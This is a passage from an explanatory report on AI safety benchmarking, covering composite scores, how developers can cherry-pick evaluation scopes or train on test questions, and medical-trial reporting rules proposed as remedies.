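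Gordienko and colleagues looked for these patterns in 3,486 combinations of models and measures from the MMLU data. In 46.5% of the combinations, at least one pattern held in all 57 subjects. Majority voting produced a ranking without cycles in 94% of individual cases, compared with 67% for random orders. But many of the combinations included several nearly identical measures of accuracy, which agreed with each other. With one measure each of accuracy, speed and brevity, majority voting avoided cycles in 81% of cases. Voting across kinds of harm may produce fewer cycles than this, because models that do well on one kind of harm usually do well on others, whereas accurate models are often slow.

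If majority voting produces a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one model still beats every other. If none does, the evaluator can report a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets used to compare older machine-learning methods. Majority voting gave a full ranking on 40, a clear winner on another 21, and a shortlist on 18 of the remaining 19. But for A, B and G, the shortlist would contain all three.

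Another weakness of majority voting is that it ignores the size of the gaps. Gordienko and colleagues point out that an evaluator can give important measures extra votes, but an evaluator who does this for privacy still has to choose a weight for it.

### How reliable is a composite score?

A composite score is useful for comparing models only if they would rank in a similar order on other reasonable tests. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) studied how much safety scores depend on the test and on the software around the model. This software, known as a scaffold, may call a model several times, split a task into parts, or use one call to check the output of another.

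Gringras preregistered the main experiment, publishing the plan before collecting results. The experiment covered six leading models and four benchmarks, which tested social bias, belief in common misconceptions, over-refusal and sycophancy. Gringras added the sycophancy benchmark to the plan later, after realising that the questions first chosen did not measure a safety property. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored evaluations.

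Benchmark choice explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, and scaffold choice explained 0.5%. These figures don't measure how often the ranking changed, because a benchmark that lowers every model's score equally adds variation without changing the ranking.

One scaffold, called map-reduce, splits a question among several calls to the model and combines the answers. It reduced the pooled safety score by 7.3 percentage points, while the other two scaffolds reduced it by less than one point each. The effect also differed between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points but raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

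This is partly because map-reduce removed the multiple-choice options from most of the calls. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that asking the same questions with and without answer options changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks. The two formats also used different scoring methods, so this gap does not show that the models became more or less safe.

Gringras then estimated how reliable a composite of the four benchmarks would be, using a generalisability coefficient. In its usual form, this is

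G = V / (V + E),

where V is the variance from lasting differences between the models, and E is the variance from the particular conditions of the test, such as a model's unusual strength on one benchmark. If G is 1, all the differences between composite scores reflect lasting differences between models. If G is 0, none of them do. G is also roughly the correlation to expect between the composites from two similar sets of benchmarks.

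The estimate was 0.251, which would mean only a quarter of the variance in composite scores reflects lasting differences. But its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so the composite could be useless or very good. The large number of evaluations makes each model's score on each benchmark more precise, but does little to narrow this range, because the coefficient depends on how models vary from one benchmark to another, and there were only six models and four benchmarks.

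The number of benchmarks an evaluator needs depends heavily on where in the interval G really falls. Suppose the evaluator wants a reliability of 0.8 and the choice of benchmarks is the only source of error. They need about 48 similar benchmarks if G for four benchmarks is 0.251, but only three if it is 0.879.

Gringras concludes that these results do not support using a single composite score to decide whether to release a model. That is reasonable as a claim that evidence is lacking, but the results don't show that composites are unreliable. They also apply to only one mix of benchmarks, which includes over-refusal. Cautious models tend to do worse on over-refusal, so some disagreement is to be expected. Gringras also calls for an independent replication, because Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the models tested and also the main model used to build the testing software.

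### One number or a profile?

The case for a single score is that people have to make decisions. A company may be able to use only one model in its product, and a regulator may have to approve or reject a model. Any such decision involves some judgement about how harms compare, even if nobody writes it down. A score with published weights lets other people examine that judgement. If a company chooses B over A, a critic can point out that the choice depends on giving privacy more than a sixth of the weight, and argue that this is too much. It is much harder to criticise a decision based on someone's impression of a table.

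The alternative is a profile, which reports each category separately and leaves the reader to combine them. The reader may not do this any better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Kenneth May used the voting paradox in 1954 to explain why people's preferences sometimes form a cycle. Someone who prefers whichever option is better on more criteria can prefer A to B, B to G and G to A. A buyer who compares the three models this way may choose one only because they considered it last. Long profiles are also hard to use. AIR-Bench has 314 narrow categories, and most buyers would look at a few familiar ones or estimate an average in their heads.

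Supporters of profiles can reply that no single set of weights suits every buyer. A bank may care most about privacy and a school about self-harm. A profile also shows problems that an average hides. A model with a mean of 8% might fail on 8% of prompts in every category, or it might be like A, with low rates in three categories and 20% in privacy. The bank could use the first model with general precautions, but it would have to keep A away from customer records. A regulator may not need a single score either, because it can set a separate limit for each category.

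An evaluator can publish a model's score in each category alongside the combined score and its weights, so that readers can recalculate it with their own weights. A single score is easiest to defend when it has a particular use. A bank, for example, can explain why privacy should count for half of the total. A general leaderboard serves many kinds of buyers, so its designers have no comparable reason to choose any one set of weights. They can still rank one model above another if it scores at least as well in every category and better in at least one. For pairs such as A and B, where each model is better in some category, they could leave the order open and let each reader enter the weights.

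## How easily can a developer pick the scope that favours its model?

An evaluation with m categories has 2ᵐ − 1 possible scopes, because a developer can include or leave out each category but has to keep at least one. The four categories in the running example give 15 scopes, and model A leads under seven of them. The 12 categories in AILuminate give 4,095 scopes, and the 45 mid-sized categories in AIR-Bench give about 35 trillion.

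A developer can beat a single rival on a category average without trying every combination of categories. It can drop categories, starting with the one where its model trails most, until the model comes out ahead. Model A's developer would need to drop only privacy, and the other three categories would still look like a serious safety test. On AIR-Bench, leaving out one of the four top-level groups is enough to put Claude Sonnet 4.5 ahead of GPT-5.

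Dropping categories can't put a model ahead of a rival that beats it in every category, as HyperCLOVA X Think beat the other models on KSAFE-MM's Korea-specific part. Beating many rivals is harder than beating one, because dropping the categories where a model trails one rival may leave those where it trails another. Researchers have measured how often a favourable scope exists, though mostly with tests of ability rather than safety.

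### How far selection can change a ranking

In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024), Roque, Soares and colleagues compared 13 methods of predicting series such as road traffic and tourist numbers. They used 13 datasets (although the paper lists 14) and searched for the small sets of datasets on which each method ranked highest. By choosing four datasets, they could make six of the 13 methods (46%) rank first and 10 (77%) rank in the top three. By choosing three, they could make seven rank first and 12 rank in the top three.

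Papers that introduce forecasting methods typically use three to six datasets. Using six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%, but ten methods could still reach the top three. One method, TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets, yet a researcher could present it as the best by choosing which six to use.

These figures show only what researchers could have claimed. They would probably be lower for safety categories, where few models would move from first place to last.

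Even a small change of scope can replace the leader. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 4,576 models by their average on six benchmarks. Two of the six, MMLU-Pro (exam questions) and BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the leader dropped to fourth place, although nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten and only about 3% of all pairs of models changed order.

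With random weights on the six benchmarks, the leader changed in 38% of 10,000 draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. When the weights stayed close to equal, the leader changed in 12% of draws. Many of the models are close variants of one another, so a new leader may differ little from the old one, but a developer needs only a tiny lead to advertise first place.

Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. Dropping a benchmark is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the distinction is not sharp, but it does affect how a report looks to readers. They would probably question a safety score that gave privacy a weight of 1%, but they might not notice if privacy were left out.

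*Position* (Oh, 2026) measured how many tasks someone would have to remove to reverse the order of two models. It covered ten leaderboards in fields such as language, speech and forecasting, and compared up to 20 of the top models on each. Removing a fifth of the tasks or fewer reversed between 32% and 75% of pairs, depending on the leaderboard. The one-fifth limit is less useful for short lists. Removing a single category erases Model B's lead over Model A, but that category is a quarter of the list, so the lead would still count as robust under this limit.

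### Why a significance test doesn't expose selection

A selective report can also pass a test of statistical significance. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (Komiyama and Maehara, 2018) compares two standard methods of sorting data into classes, logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees. The trees did better on average over 66 datasets. But when the researchers picked the five datasets that most favoured logistic regression, it looked significantly better than the trees (p = 0.003).

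The reason is that an ordinary significance test assumes nobody chose the results. Suppose two models are equally good overall and differ only by chance from one dataset to the next. If a developer has N results and can publish whichever one it likes, the chance of finding at least one that is significant in its favour at the 5% level is

1 − 0.95ᴺ.

With 12 results to choose from, that is 46%.

Requiring the developer to publish more results doesn't help if it can still leave many out. If it always publishes the best third, those results will average roughly one standard deviation above zero, whether it started with nine results or 90. To be significant, the average of n results has to exceed about 1.64/√n standard deviations, which is 0.95 for three results but only 0.30 for 30. A false claim of improvement therefore becomes easier to make as the number of results grows. Komiyama and Maehara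 prove that, with enough datasets, a developer that publishes fewer than half of its results can make a false improvement look significant.

They considered a stricter significance test that assumes the developer picked its best results. But readers would need to know how many results the developer chose from, and the test would miss many real improvements. They prefer to have an inspector draw other datasets at random after publication, run both methods on them and check whether the published advantage is larger than it should be. In the example with 66 datasets, an inspector who drew five at random detected the selection in 959 of 1,000 trials.

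An inspector would find model A's omission harder to detect, because its developer dropped only one category of four, privacy. An inspector who retested one category at random would pick privacy only a quarter of the time. Random retesting also needs an agreed list to draw from and treats the items on it as interchangeable. That is reasonable for datasets that test the same skill, but less so for weapons and privacy.

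### Would more tasks solve the problem?

People often reply that rankings are fragile because benchmarks have too few tasks. Averaging over more independent tasks reduces noise and gives each task less weight, so dropping one has less effect.

There is some evidence that ranking models by all available benchmarks predicts their order on other benchmarks better than ranking them by a curated set. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected 5,371 developer-published scores for 354 versions and settings of models on 148 benchmarks. They ranked the models both ways, using a curated set of ten, and tested each ranking against benchmarks they had held back. For models with at least three scores on the curated set, the average rank correlation was 0.80 with the curated set and 0.84 with all available benchmarks. The gain was about the same whether they weighted benchmarks equally or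 gave less weight to similar ones.

The main objection is that tasks overlap. Suppose each task gives a slightly misleading picture of a model, and the errors on any two tasks have a correlation of r. Then n tasks reduce the error in the average only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent tasks would. If r is 0.5, 12 tasks are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of tasks is worth more than two.

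Real benchmarks overlap a great deal. Sha and Zhao estimate how many independent dimensions a set of scores has by splitting the variation between models into uncorrelated components. If λ is a component's share of the variation, the estimate is

1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … ).

The Open LLM Leaderboard's six benchmarks score 1.7 on a scale where six unrelated benchmarks with equal variation would score 6 and six that all measured the same thing would score 1. Another benchmark tests how well models call software functions, and its 20 categories fall into seven groups. Three of the 20 test simple function calls in Python, Java and JavaScript, and models that do well in one language usually do well in the others.

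Oh adds that fragility stayed about the same whether the analysis used seven of MMLU's subjects or all 57. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Oh's measures of fragility would stay roughly the same even if the tasks were completely independent. Oh counts a comparison as fragile if the leader wins too few of the tasks, if its lead is small relative to the variation between tasks, or if removing a small share of tasks reverses the order. All three measures are proportions or ratios, which settle at a fixed value as the number of tasks grows.

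Developers can also use overlap to improve a model's ranking by adding tests that resemble the ones it already does well on. Splitting fraud into three categories put model A ahead of B even with privacy included, and adding two more fraud benchmarks would have the same effect if A kept its lead on them. In Lin and Lin's data, listing existing benchmarks several times moved models by 1.95 places on average when every listing had equal weight. The average fell to 0.63 places when they gave less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions. Both shifts are small in a list of 354 models, though they could matter near the top.

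Adding tasks can make a ranking steadier if developers have to report all of them, but if they can pick which ones to report, it gives them more results to choose from.

### Training on the test is a different problem

A developer can also improve its position by training the model on the benchmark's own questions. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks each model would have to train on to reach first place. They assumed that training gives a perfect score on the chosen tasks and changes nothing else. The table shows the number for the median model under four ways of combining the tasks:

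| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

When models are ranked by mean score, a developer does best to train on the tasks with the most room for improvement until the gains cover its model's total deficit. Model A trails B by a total of 6 points across the four categories and fails on 20% of privacy prompts, so training on those prompts alone could put it first. A large gain on one task helps less when models are ranked by mean win rate, because a model that already beats most rivals on that task has few left to overtake.

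These medians include many weak models. A strong model usually needs fewer tasks, and under the mean, 14% of the models on MMLU could reach first place with five subjects or fewer. However, real training may raise scores only partly and make the model worse at other tasks. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest sufficient set of tasks is computationally hard in general under the mean win rate, but this gives little protection in practice because they could solve the problem exactly for both of these benchmarks.

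*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes versions of T5, a small, older language model, trained on the test questions of HELM Lite, a Stanford leaderboard for general ability. One version beat the leaderboard's best score on nine of ten tests and scored zero on the tenth.

Unlike training on the test, choosing the scope doesn't change the model's answers, only which of them people see. If A's developer trained the model on the privacy prompts, its score on them would become misleading, because A might still reveal addresses when users asked in other ways. If the developer left privacy out instead, every figure it published would be accurate. The omission would need no extra computing power and would leave no trace in the model.

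Training a model for the test and selecting which results to report need different remedies. Keeping the prompts secret makes it hard to train on them, but a developer can still withhold a bad result. Fixing the list of categories stops developers from choosing the ones that favour their model, but they then know exactly what to train for.

Developers can also use different versions of a model for different tests. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the company's team had done this with Llama 4 to get better results, and that the results "were fudged a little bit". This can produce a score that no model achieved. If one company owned both A and B, it could report A's results for fraud, self-harm and weapons and B's for privacy. The mean would be 4.25%, below A's 8.0% and B's 6.5%.

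### What developers report about safety

Developers have even more freedom in how they test safety than in how they test ability, because people disagree about what a safety test should measure. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns that developers can report the benchmarks that favour their models, and says this is a particular problem for qualities that are hard to define, such as "responsible" outputs.

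Stanford HAI recorded which benchmark results developers had published for seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. It looked at nine benchmarks of general ability and nine of responsible AI, such as HarmBench, BBQ and SimpleQA. Developers had published 36 of the 63 possible results for ability, but only five of the 63 for responsible AI. Three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5, and four of the seven models had no published responsible AI results.

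The gaps don't mean that the companies skipped safety testing. Stanford HAI notes that they run their own tests, but rarely publish results on benchmarks that outsiders can compare. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that seven of nine AI companies publish safety figures and six compare new versions of their models with earlier ones. These figures usually appear in a system card or model card, the report that a company publishes with a new model. Recent cards cover different things:

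- OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gives the share of safe responses in each category.
- Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives changes in safety and refusals since Gemini 3 Pro.
- Meta's card for Llama 4 covers cyberattacks, weapons such as chemical and biological ones, and child safety.
- xAI's card for Grok 4.1 covers malicious requests in several languages.

Each card can show whether a company's models are improving, but a buyer can't use the cards to rank the companies. Readers also can't check that the company tested the model it now sells. *Silent Updates* found no public mechanism that ties a published evaluation to the exact version in use.

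*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on categories that developers have stopped reporting. The researchers examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and scored each on seven subjects, from 0 for no mention to 3 for a detailed evaluation. The subjects included bias, privacy, sensitive content such as hate speech, and environmental costs. Meta reported detailed tests of bias for its early models, up to Llama 2, but mentioned the subject only vaguely for its most recent release. The researchers found similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

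Across all developers, the average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The average for bias fell from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter. Each quarter includes a different mix of companies and sometimes only a few models, so changes within a single company are better evidence than these averages.

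Scores for how much detail developers gave about privacy were low throughout. In the researchers' sample, Anthropic averaged 0.11, OpenAI 0.47, Meta 0.5 and Google 1.27. The scores don't measure how well the companies' models protected privacy, but they suggest that model A's developer could leave privacy out without attracting much attention.

### Deliberate selection and innocent causes

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. Some described deliberate choices. One company representative said bias is "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said companies don't report environmental effects because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Others blamed a shortage of researchers or good tests. Reuel and colleagues accept that explanation for privacy, where reliable methods are lacking, but not for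 environmental effects, which developers used to report regularly.

These interviews show that reputation affects what companies report, but not that a developer dropped a safety category because its model had done badly in it. The published research does not seem to include a clear case of that. Researchers could look for one by comparing a developer's report with independent tests of its model. If models regularly did worse in the categories their developers left out, chance or cost would be a poor explanation for the omissions. Many independent tests exist for bias and sensitive content.

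Innocent reasons for leaving out a category differ in how well they explain the gap and how much they affect the ranking.

Cost is a good reason to run a smaller test, but not necessarily a narrower one, because a developer can save money by using fewer prompts in every category. This makes the results noisier but keeps the scope the same. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) finds that when evaluators drop whole tasks, they mostly choose by rule of thumb and rarely check whether the smaller set preserves the ranking. The paper shows that they could check, and compares ways of choosing tasks that keep the ranking as close as possible to the original.

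Saturation, when nearly all models score close to the maximum, is a less worrying reason to drop a category. Doing so will rarely change the ranking, except between models that were almost tied. It could still hide a worse score from a new model.

Confidentiality can justify withholding prompts and answers about weapons, because they might help an attacker. It is a weaker reason to withhold the failure rate, which reveals much less. Some results are also missing because the benchmark did not exist when the developer released the model.

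An innocent omission can change a ranking as much as a deliberate one. For example, leaving out privacy, as MLCommons did in v0.5, puts model A ahead. To judge the motive, a reader needs to know whether the developer chose the scope before seeing the results, and a preregistered plan would show this.

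## Which reporting rules would prevent cherry-picked scopes?

No single reporting rule would prevent cherry-picked scopes. The most effective rule would require a core set of categories chosen by an outside body, because developers would then have to test harms they would rather skip. Other rules, such as publishing the plan in advance, mainly make selection easier to detect. Medical researchers have tried several of these rules on clinical trials, where investigators can also measure many outcomes and report only the flattering ones.

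### Preregister the categories and weights

A preregistered plan for models A and B would list the four categories and their weights, the number of prompts in each, the judge and its instructions, the treatment of refusals and the exact model versions. If A's developer later published an average that left out privacy, anyone could check the plan and see that the category was missing. Readers could also detect a less obvious change, such as halving the weight on privacy after seeing the results.

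Some medical evidence suggests that registration makes a large difference. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had registered in advance, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 trials published later had registered before publication, and only two (8%) found such a benefit. But 12 of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, so nearly half might have reported a success if their investigators had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards.

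This comparison can't prove that registration caused the drop, because other changes around 2000 could be responsible. Kaplan and Irvin rule out one alternative, that later trials compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, since the share using a placebo hardly changed (60% before and 64% after). A shortage of effective new heart drugs, which they also discuss, is harder to exclude. The timing is also a problem, because the US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in February 2000, but 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before that year. Many of them probably registered when they were already under way.

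Registration also doesn't stop investigators from departing from their plans. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in 2015. They compared each report with the plan made before the trial began:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Planned main outcomes reported correctly | 76% |
| Planned secondary outcomes reported correctly | 55% |
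| New outcomes added without saying so, per trial | 5.4 |
| Trials that needed a correction letter | 58 of 67 |
| Correction letters the journals published | 23 of 58 |

All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline that tells authors to declare any change of outcome. Two of them, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, rejected every letter. The *New England Journal* replied that interested readers could compare the reports with the plans themselves. That comparison had taken the researchers one to seven hours per trial. Both journals also said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although the trial reports included several unplanned ones.

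COMPare did not measure whether the changes made the treatments look better. An earlier review, which Goldacre and colleagues cite, found eight studies that did. In those studies, switching outcomes favoured significant results in half of the trials.

Showing the plan to peer reviewers may not help much either. *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End-Points of Randomised Trials (the PRE-REPORT study)* (Jones, Adams and colleagues, 2022) tested this at 13 journals, which began giving reviewers a summary of each trial's registered main outcome. The share of published trials with a main outcome that matched a clear registered one was 38% before the change and 40% after, but the result was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement. A more thorough procedure is *Discrepancy review*, in which a reviewer compares the registration with the manuscript on 18 points and sends the editor a list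 of differences.

AI evaluators can check a report against its plan more easily than medical journals can, because they can write the plan as a file that the testing software reads. A program can then compare the published categories and weights with the plan in seconds.

Preregistration is much weaker for AI in another respect, because a developer can see results before registering a plan. A drug trial takes years and needs patients, so investigators can't secretly run it beforehand. A developer can privately test its model on a few hundred privacy prompts, see the failures and then register a plan that leaves out privacy. It could also register 15 plans, one for each possible combination of the four categories, and publish only the one that favours its model. Medical investigators sometimes edit the registry instead. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered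 on ClinicalTrials.gov* links changes in registered main outcomes to significant results, and notes that a substantial proportion of trials make such changes after they have started.

To prevent this, an outside body would have to keep the prompts secret until the plan was public, and preferably run the test itself. A public registry would also have to date every plan, keep old versions and list plans that never led to published results. These precautions take time and money, and a developer that already suspects where its model is weak could still register a narrow plan that avoids those areas.

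CONSORT allows changes to a preregistered plan as long as authors declare and explain them, and COMPare counted declared changes as correct reporting. This addresses the common complaint that plans are often wrong. The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine*, for example, told the COMPare team that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Gringras also declared a change, the late addition of a sycophancy benchmark, in an addendum to the plan.

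### Publish every category, with counts and denominators

If developers had to publish results for every category they tested, they could no longer hide a bad result inside an average or leave it out. The closest medical precedent is the CONSORT supplement on reporting harms. *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023), its current version, recommends reporting the number of participants behind each result, both absolute and relative differences, and zeros where no harm occurred.

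In one of their examples, a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide, thyroid cancer occurred in none of 4,717 patients on the drug and none of 4,715 on placebo. These zeros are informative because the groups were large. By the rule of three, the true rate over the course of the trial was probably below about 0.06%. Severe low blood sugar occurred in 31 patients on the drug and 55 on placebo, so the drug cut the risk by 44% in relative terms but by only half a percentage point in absolute terms. Model A's developer could similarly advertise half as many weapons failures as model B, but the counts, 2 of 100 and 4 of 100, show how little evidence supports that claim.

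The choice of denominator matters most when models refuse at different rates. Model D's 35 unsafe answers were 3.2% of the answers it gave but 1.8% of the prompts it received, so a report should give the total numbers of answers and prompts.

Junqueira and colleagues warn about several ways to follow such a rule on paper while hiding harms. Each has a counterpart in AI testing:

- **Thresholds.** Some trials report only harms that affect at least 5% of participants. If evaluators did this with A and B, weapons would vanish from both models' results.
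- **Grouping.** Investigators can make a serious harm less visible by merging it with a milder one, such as migraine with headache. A developer could merge privacy with weapons, which is enough to put A ahead of B.
- **Exclusions before the start.** Some trials give everyone the drug first and drop the people it harms. A developer could do something similar by running a pilot and then removing the prompts its model failed, on the grounds that they were badly written.
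- **Repeated events.** The share of patients with at least one headache says nothing about how many headaches each had. For a chatbot, the share of conversations with a failure can similarly hide how many failures each conversation contained.

To block these evasions, evaluators would have to fix the categories in advance and report every prompt they removed, with the reason.

The main drawback of publishing every category is that readers have more numbers to misread. If an evaluator compared two equally safe models on each of AIR-Bench's 314 narrow categories, testing each separately at the 5% level, up to about 16 would show a significant difference by chance. Critics could cherry-pick from these differences as easily as developers could. Evaluators can reduce this problem by naming a few main comparisons in advance and presenting the rest as detail.

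A guideline also achieves little if nobody enforces it. Junqueira and colleagues looked at reviews covering 522 trials and found that between 9% and 69% of trials followed each item in the supplement's 2004 version. Reporting had improved only slightly since 2004. They also cited evidence that published reports of psychiatric drug trials left out more than half of the deaths and suicides. They proposed moving the items on harms into the main CONSORT guideline, which more journals endorse. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) has since updated that guideline.

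### Name the categories left out

The previous rule applies only to categories that the developer tested, so a developer that never ran a privacy test would have no privacy results to publish. A further rule could require developers to list the harms they left out and give a reason for each. CONSORT's harms supplement similarly recommends that authors explain why they omitted an outcome and say where readers can find the data.

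Following this rule takes only a paragraph or two, but few evaluators do it. Yu and colleagues found that only 34% of 210 safety benchmarks list the risks they don't cover. Medical researchers often fail to explain omissions too. *An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias* covered 42 studies that tracked health outcomes before and after a new intervention. Of 388 outcomes, 132 (34%) appeared in the protocol but not in the published results. The studies' researchers explained only 28% of all the discrepancies, which also included new outcomes and changes in which outcome was the main one.

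Deciding what counts as an omission is difficult because nobody can list every harm a chatbot might do. Evaluators therefore need an agreed list to compare against. Without one, a developer could name a few harmless omissions and leave out the embarrassing one. If the list were AIR-Bench's 45 mid-sized categories, HarmBench would have to name the 33 it doesn't cover.

A developer can also give vague reasons for not testing a category, such as "out of scope" or "limited resources". A useful reason is one that others can check. For example, a developer might say that no public set of privacy prompts exists in Korean, or that a regulator holds the results. If a rival of similar size has tested the same category, limited resources are a weak excuse.

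Naming the omitted categories does not prevent omissions, but it shows readers what is missing. A buyer who sees only three good results may never think of privacy, but could ask for a test or run one if the report also said "privacy: not tested".

### Show the ranking under other scopes and weights

A specification curve displays the result under every reasonable combination of choices instead of only the one its author prefers. Gringras planned one with 18 combinations of benchmarks, models and ways of handling unreadable answers, and a broader one with 384. For A and B, an evaluator could combine five scopes with three severity weights for weapons. The table shows which model has the lower weighted average, and by how many percentage points:

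| Scope | Weapons weight 1 | Weapons weight 3 | Weapons weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four categories | B by 1.5 | B by 0.3 | A by 0.9 |
| Without fraud | B by 3.3 | B by 1.2 | A by 0.7 |
| Without self-harm | B by 3.0 | B by 1.0 | A by 0.8 |
| Without privacy | A by 3.0 | A by 2.6 | A by 2.3 |
| Without weapons | B by 2.7 | same | same |

There are 13 different results, because the weapons weight has no effect when weapons is left out. B leads in seven and A in six. Dropping privacy or raising the weapons weight to 10 can change the order, but dropping fraud or self-harm never does. This pattern is more useful than the count, because it lets readers limit their debate to whether to include privacy and how much weight to give weapons.

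The count is easy to manipulate. If A's developer added weights of 20 and 50, A would lead in all eight extra results, bringing its total to 14 wins out of 21. Evaluators should therefore also preregister the list of combinations, and readers should not treat the share of wins as the probability that a model is safer.

A curve also can't include a category that nobody tested. Suppose A's developer tests only fraud, self-harm and weapons. A leads in all three, so it would lead under every scope and every set of weights. The curve would look stable because the one category that could change the order is missing. This rule works only alongside a rule that covers omissions.

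The curve takes almost no extra work to produce, because the evaluator reuses results it already has. If the developer has published its counts for every category, outsiders can draw the curve for scopes and weights themselves. They need the models' full responses only to vary other choices, such as the judge or its threshold. Evaluators can score saved responses again, which has no real equivalent in medicine, because nobody can go back and measure a patient's blood pressure with a different instrument after a trial has ended.

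### Use a core set chosen by someone else

In medicine, a core outcome set is a minimum list of outcomes that every trial of a given disease should measure and report. The equivalent for AI would be a list of harms that every developer has to report on, using prompts, a judge and weights that the developer doesn't control. If the list included privacy, A's developer could not leave it out.

Whether researchers use these sets varies enormously. Hughes, Clarke and Williamson (2021), in *A systematic review finds Core Outcome Set uptake varies widely*, looked for studies of uptake among 337 published sets and found them for only 17. These are some of the results:

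| Core outcome set | Outcomes in the set | Trials that measured all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 7, plus 1 for trials of a year or more | up to 82% |
| Hip fracture | 5 | 12% |
| Fall injury | 5 | 3% |
| Spinal cord injury | 1 | 3% |

List length doesn't explain these differences, because trials mostly ignored even the set with a single outcome. Hughes and colleagues suggest that endorsement by regulators led more trials to use the rheumatoid arthritis set. The US Food and Drug Administration endorsed it in 1996 and the European Medicines Agency in 1998, and its use rose afterwards. Trials funded by industry, which usually needs the regulators' approval, were also more likely to use it. But the evidence is mixed. Trials used a set for osteoarthritis less often over time, possibly because regulators gave inconsistent advice.

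Stanford HAI found that AI developers rarely publish results on common safety tests. If core sets spread as they have in medicine, developers would adopt one mainly when regulators or large customers insisted on it. Unlike drug companies, AI developers don't usually need a regulator's approval for each new product, so endorsement alone might have less effect on them.

People can agree on what to measure and still measure it in different ways. Four of the 26 uptake studies mention a lack of agreed or validated measures as a possible reason for low uptake. An AI developer required to report on privacy could meet the requirement with an easy privacy test. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, models' privacy ranks agreed poorly across benchmarks, so the outside body would have to specify the prompts and the judge as well as the category.

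A core set written by an outside body stops each developer from choosing its own scope, but the set can still favour some models over others. A disease has a fairly well-defined group of patients whose symptoms suggest what to measure, but a general chatbot has users with very different needs. Companies, researchers and the public would disagree about which categories to include, and contentious ones might be dropped first. MLCommons' AILuminate, one of the closest existing things to a core set, does not cover social bias. Publishing who wrote the list and which categories they rejected would make it easier to judge whether the set favours some models.

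### Limit the claim to the scope tested

The simplest rule is to limit claims to what was tested. A's developer could truthfully say that its model failed less often than B on 300 prompts about fraud, self-harm and weapons, but not that A is safer. Khan and Hadfield-Menell would also limit such claims to the scoring set-up used, since another judge might produce a different order.

This rule reduces the benefit of choosing a flattering scope, though it doesn't stop anyone from doing so. Junqueira and colleagues recommend something similar for drugs, advising trial authors to avoid the word "safe" because readers may take it to mean that a treatment does no harm or that its benefits outweigh the harms. They also point out that vague phrases such as "well tolerated" are common in abstracts, which are often the only part of a paper that people can read for free.

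If a rule requires safety claims to state their scope, developers are most likely to evade it by describing the scope precisely on page 90 of a technical report and writing "our safest model" in the announcement. To be effective, the rule has to cover the headline, the chart and the advertisement. Companies would lose a good slogan, and ordinary buyers would find the longer claim harder to follow. But "Fewer failures than B on fraud, self-harm and weapons; privacy not tested" is still short enough for a chart title.

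### What AI rules require in late 2026

Current laws and standards mostly govern how developers manage severe risks. None of the five below requires developers to test their models for a fixed list of everyday harms such as fraud, self-harm and privacy leaks.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025 to providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, they must evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and conduct and document adversarial tests to find and reduce systemic risks. The Act's definition of these risks, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers significant effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that can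 spread at scale. Privacy leaks could qualify, but Article 55 doesn't list them or any other category.

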